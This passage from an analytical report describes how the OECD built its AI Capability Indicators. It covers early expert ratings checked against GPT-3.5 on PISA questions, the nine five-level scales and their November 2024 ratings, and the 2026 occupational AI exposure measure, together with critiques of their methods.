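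In July 2022, twelve experts rated how confident they were that AI or a robot could do each task. Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% depending on the task. Tasks for dental assistants, which depended largely on retrieving information, scored much higher than those requiring precise hand movements. Kalamova reports "full consensus" on nine of the 13 tasks, a misleading term that means at least seven of the twelve experts gave the same answer. Across all the tasks, Hernández-Orallo's average confidence was 30% and Avrin's was 73%.

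Some of the variation may have come from how the exams described the tasks. Experts were 19% confident that a machine could give a client a chemical wave, which had a long description, and 35% confident that it could give a manicure, which had a short one. Kalamova could not tell whether a manicure is easier or safer to automate or whether the short description left out the difficulties. Another task required a 3D computer model of a part but did not specify whether the part belonged to a cup or a car, and some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

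In a second trial in September, the team tried to connect tasks with capabilities. For each task, they selected the few capabilities that seemed most relevant from a list of 18 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. Experts then rated AI on each capability at one of three levels. This resembled Avrin's method of testing components as well as the whole, except that the experts were estimating the performance of components nobody had tested. The experts found the categories unclear and were unsure what "human level" meant on the scale.

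### Tests that machines had actually taken

The project also examined evaluations in which AI systems had actually taken tests. One chapter of Volume 2 covers campaigns by LNE and its US counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It presents a method for sorting the tasks in these campaigns by type, field of application and difficulty, to find which capabilities had been tested and which had not. Raters also assessed eight of the campaigns for validity, consistency and fairness, but the chapter does not offer a new score for AI.

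Direct tests also have gaps. In 2021, Elliott called their usefulness to the project an open question, because many experts thought they were too narrow for outsiders to learn much from them about how AI compares with people. The OECD adds that such tests exist mainly in areas where researchers are already active. Researchers seldom test systems on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for them, so an education minister who wants to know how far AI is from some distant capability may find no results.

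In 2023, the project commissioned researchers to run OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions, which allowed the experts' ratings to be compared with actual AI performance. The experts had rated 16 of the science questions, and GPT-3.5 solved 12 of them. The experts had been confident that AI could solve 11 of those 12, and their average rating for the other was 47%. They had rated two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed as more likely than not to be solvable, at 55% and 62%. The OECD concludes that experts, though often uncertain, can correctly assess the current state of AI.

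That conclusion is too generous. If any average above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions, but predicting success every time would have been right on 12. Sixteen questions are too few to show much skill at telling hard questions from easy ones. The comparison may also understate the experts' accuracy, because they were rating what a large project could build from existing techniques, while GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had tailored to PISA. It may have failed questions that an adapted system would have solved.

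The results in other subjects are a less direct check on the experts' ratings, because the experts had rated AI on PIAAC's questions for adults rather than on PISA's. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that both models did better than the average student in reading, so the experts' high ratings for literacy look sound. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 answered 35% of the tasks correctly in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. This seems to support the experts who had doubted that one system could handle the whole numeracy test, at least for the models of the time.

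### Why the project changed its method

Expert judgement worked best on reading, where researchers already had systems and benchmarks that resembled the test. Until 2021, AI researchers had paid less attention to mathematical reasoning, and they mostly studied theorem proving and word problems rather than the charts and everyday calculations in PIAAC's numeracy test. This seriously limits the method, because ratings are most useful for capabilities that nobody has tested directly, and experts often know least about those.

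The exercises were also slow. Experts spent several hours on each one, and the staff spent much longer recruiting them and keeping them involved. Because a year's progress in AI research could turn a No into a Yes, a rating meant little unless everyone had the same date in mind.

The OECD therefore decided to base its measures on direct tests wherever good ones existed. It kept small groups of familiar experts to choose and interpret those tests, and to estimate AI's performance where there were no results. In 2023 and 2024 the team began to combine the test results with the experts' estimates, which led to the five-level scales of 2025.

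## What did the OECD build from this work, and who uses it?

The OECD released a beta version of the five-level scales on 3 June 2025 as its AI Capability Indicators, and invited researchers and policy makers to suggest changes. Each of the nine scales compares AI with one broad human capability: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world).

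### Making the scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales with the project team, according to the OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). In late 2024, 25 other researchers reviewed the results, some looking at the whole framework and others at a single scale in their own field.

Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that domain. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved, and the upper levels describe what remained. Each level is meant to differ in kind from the one below it, not just represent a better score.

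The OECD's chapter on the nine scales shows that the mix of direct tests and expert estimates varied greatly between scales. For vision, Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The team also gathered judgements from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT on 32 component skills.

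Other authors had much less evidence. Elena Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but no benchmark that fully covered the top two levels. Christian Lebiere rated knowledge, learning and memory by working out from systems' designs what they could store, retrieve and learn. For creativity, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi relied on examples of what AI had produced, so a 3 for creativity has much weaker support than a 3 for vision.

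### The problem-solving scale, level by level

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who both contributed to the 2021 volume, wrote the problem-solving scale. Its levels depend largely on how much of the problem someone has worked out before the machine starts.

- **Level 1:** The problem comes in precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints. Typical tasks are scheduling and diagnosing a simple illness from structured test results.
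- **Level 2:** The problem uses the standard concepts of a field such as engineering or medicine. The system has to combine calculation with reasoning about space, time and how a situation might change.
- **Level 3:** The problem comes in everyday language, like a word problem in a school test, and the system has to turn it into a form it can solve. This level also includes working out what people intend and answering ethical questions that someone has put directly.
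- **Level 4:** Nobody states the problem. The system has to notice it in a complex social situation, find an approach and learn from the experience.
- **Level 5:** The problem is unstructured, needs knowledge from several fields and interacts with other problems. Detecting bullying and resolving conflicts are among the examples.

A program that fills a hospital rota from a table of hours and rules works at level 1. Working out the rules from only a ward manager's email about a staffing problem is closer to level 3. At level 4, the program would have to notice the problem from how staff behave.

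The OECD placed AI at level 2 because of symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and can outperform people at narrow tasks such as planning deliveries. Language models could accept a problem in everyday words, which is a level 3 capability, but Forbus and Kyllonen put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts thought hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, made language models too brittle. They thought this still applied to the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in late 2024.

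### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD rated the best systems available in November 2024, and gave these reasons:

| Domain | Rating | Systems behind the rating | What AI still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from hallucinations |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Inferring what people intend |
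| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and checkers | Reliably solving problems put in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Judging its own work and adapting it to the setting |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning by interacting with the world |
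| Vision | 3 | The best specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | Working in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks, reliable work with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD attributes partly to how it built the scales. Each scale runs from problems AI has already solved to problems it hasn't, so present-day AI tends to fall in the middle. The ratings therefore can't show that AI is equally advanced in vision and language, or halfway to human performance in either.

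The ratings don't describe any single system either. The creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, while the OECD considered language models typical level 2 systems. The problem-solving rating of 2 is based on programs that can't hold a conversation. The table combines the achievements of separate systems as if one machine had them all, which Hernández-Orallo had warned against in 2021.

The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. In one chapter, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability. In another, it says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects, although a specific system may lack some. Language models received a 3 for language under the looser rule, despite their weak reasoning, hallucinations and inability to keep learning. Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 for metacognition, but the published rating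 is 2.

### What remained from 2021

Many contributors to the 2021 volume also worked on the indicators. Four of them, Lucy Cheke, Forbus, Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen, had advised the OECD team as "critical friends" when it prepared that volume. In its technical report on the indicators, the OECD (2025) names Cohn, Forbus, Graesser, Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen among the authors and thanks Ackerman, Avrin, Baker, Cheke, Davis, O'Neil and Rüschoff for reviews or advice. The group included both supporters and opponents of giving human tests to machines.

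The OECD also kept the mixture of evidence and continued to measure AI against human capabilities. It argues that human abilities change little over time, so a scale based on them should stay useful as benchmarks are replaced.

Human tests lost most of their role. The OECD now writes that PISA and PIAAC are mainly useful for this purpose as inspiration for new AI tests. But Forbus and Kyllonen listed human tests that researchers could adapt into AI benchmarks, and they still explain some of their levels by comparing them with exam questions.

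Elliott's 2021 framework included tests of whole tasks as well as single capabilities. The indicators cover only capabilities, because the economy contains tens of thousands of tasks, and most of them combine several capabilities that AI may affect differently. Tasks now serve mainly as examples. On the manipulation scale, these include putting cereal boxes into cases at level 1, setting a table at level 3, and helping someone dress at level 5.

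Some similarities are weaker evidence of continuity. The nine domains overlap with the 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo and Vold had listed, but the OECD says only that the domains derive from human psychology. Robotic intelligence, which requires a machine to coordinate its other capabilities, resembles Avrin's robot that must find and fetch an object, though the OECD does not credit him. The link is firmer for metacognition, because Hernández-Orallo had asked in 2021 for scales that do not depend on a human population, and he and Chen described the demands of each level without reference to people or AI.

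The "PISA for AI" became a longer-term goal. The OECD team's blog post about the release, *From PISA to AI*, presents the indicators as groundwork for a future set of tests.

### Limits the OECD acknowledges

The OECD admits that some scales compare AI with average human performance and others with experts. On the creativity scale, a machine as creative as the general population is at level 4, and level 5 requires work equal to that of world-class creators. On the vision scale, a machine reaches level 5 if it matches ordinary human sight. The standard on the manipulation scale is a skilled person working under strict time limits.

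The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the full range of human abilities. A machine could equal an ordinary adult in every domain and still not meet this benchmark, because level 5 includes writing an international bestseller.

The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination. The knowledge scale puts overcoming it at level 5, and the language scale puts critical thinking at the same level. But the metacognition scale requires a system to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that the experts disagreed about how hard hallucination would be to fix, and that a later version may need to reconcile the scales.

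It also lists overlapping capabilities and groups of cooperating AI systems as issues it has yet to address, and acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. The scales don't cover abilities that people lack entirely, though the OECD may add them.

The technical report was very probably published on 14 November 2025. The project's web page gives that date for a 243-page publication, close to the 245 pages in a library record of the OECD (2025) report. A Chinese website that reposted the report dates it 3 June 2025, but the indicators came out that day, and the report's abstract refers back to their release and to feedback on it. There are nine indicators. Some summaries count ten because they include a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release and added in the technical report.

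### The updates planned for 2026

The original timetable ended with a proposal for regular updates, and in June 2025 the OECD announced its plans for them. It would revise the ratings at the beginning of 2026. It would also recruit a panel of experts during 2025 and survey them monthly from 2026, following the University of Chicago's model for surveying economists. In 2026, expert groups would study research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs, and a workshop would choose which levels needed new tests, with development to start in 2027.

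In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ratings, expert panel or workshop on tests. A workshop could have taken place without appearing there, but new ratings would be of little use unless the OECD published them. The team had meanwhile continued its work on jobs. For a conference session on 1 April, the OECD's *AI’s Implications for work* (2026) announced a database of what AI means for different occupations, along with first findings.

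The delay matters most for language models. The OECD had left o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models that followed the o1 preview, for the next edition. Language models have since become far better at hard academic questions, as their scores on Humanity's Last Exam show. A level 1 rating for language models in problem solving is no longer defensible. The overall rating of 2 also looks too low, because the experts had withheld level 3 mainly because they considered language models brittle.

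The language rating needs a new justification, but not necessarily a higher number. Language models were only just at level 3 in 2024 because they reasoned poorly, and that objection is now much weaker. But level 4 also requires command of all forms of communication and of some languages with little training data, which an academic exam does not test. The physical ratings may be less out of date, because the main obstacle between levels 2 and 3 for manipulation is handling clutter, which Prunty and colleagues still considered a weakness of AI in 2026.

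### From capabilities to occupations

On 26 May 2026 the OECD (2026) published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the nine scales to calculate an AI Capability Gap index by comparing AI's capabilities with those each occupation requires. A low value means that AI is close to meeting an occupation's requirements, which the OECD interprets as higher potential exposure over the next five to ten years.

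The OECD had set out the approach in 2025. Job experts would judge which level on each scale a sample of occupations and tasks requires. Statistical methods and AI would extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET and to its European counterpart. Analysts could then compare each requirement with what AI can do. In its simplest form, the gap in one domain is

$$g_d = r_d - a_d$$

where *r* is the level that the work requires in domain *d* and *a* is AI's rating there.

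The OECD's example in 2025 was a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils with different needs. It tentatively put this task at level 5 for language, because the teacher must explain things clearly to pupils of different abilities and backgrounds. It also put the task at level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving, because the teacher has to notice what is preventing a pupil from understanding. The gaps between these levels and AI's ratings of November 2024 are 5 − 3 = 2 for language, 5 − 2 = 3 for social interaction and 4 − 2 = 2 for problem solving, or 7 in total. This sum illustrates the principle for one demanding task and is not the OECD's 2026 score for teachers.

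The gaps for groups of occupations also appear to combine several domains, because some are larger than 3, the maximum for a single domain with the 2024 ratings. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026) gives the smallest gap as 0.8, for office and administrative support, followed by 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 2.6 for sales. The largest gap is 6.4, for community and social service, and legal occupations and education both have 5.8.

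Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero, while chief executives, psychiatrists, firefighters and judges have some of the largest. If the index uses the combined profile of AI, a gap of zero doesn't show that any single system can do the job, because the required capabilities may be spread across several systems that nobody has connected.

According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD does not intend the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. The results also depend on when the AI ratings were made. The project's page presents them as "current" capabilities, but the index probably uses the November 2024 ratings, the only ones the OECD had published by then. According to InvestmentNews, a rise of one level in AI's cognitive capabilities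 would extend high exposure to computing and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If the problem-solving rating is already too low, part of that rise has already happened, and the published gaps understate those jobs' exposure.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that exposure indices vary widely with their method. Its *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), published before the OECD's measure, reported that recent indices based on AI capabilities tend to give high scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD's index also gives administrative work a high score, but it puts chief executives among the least exposed and production workers among the most. One likely reason is that it covers robotics and physical work as well as language and reasoning.

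### Use outside the OECD

Researchers have begun to cite the indicators. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the propensities of AI systems, cites the June 2025 report, but this doesn't show that researchers have adopted the ratings. The influence is clearer in the case of Hernández-Orallo's continuing work, though mostly his research has shaped the OECD's scales rather than the other way around.

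The European Union has the best-documented government connection to this work, because it helped pay for the technical report. The OECD hopes the indicators will help with the EU's AI Act, which requires regular monitoring of what AI can do. Neither is evidence that a regulator has relied on a rating.

Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, summarises the technical report for people who work on digital skills. The summary appears on an EU skills platform and on the skills site of the MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. It miscounts the indicators as ten and describes AI as lagging in creativity, although the OECD had rated AI 3 for creativity, the same as for language and vision.
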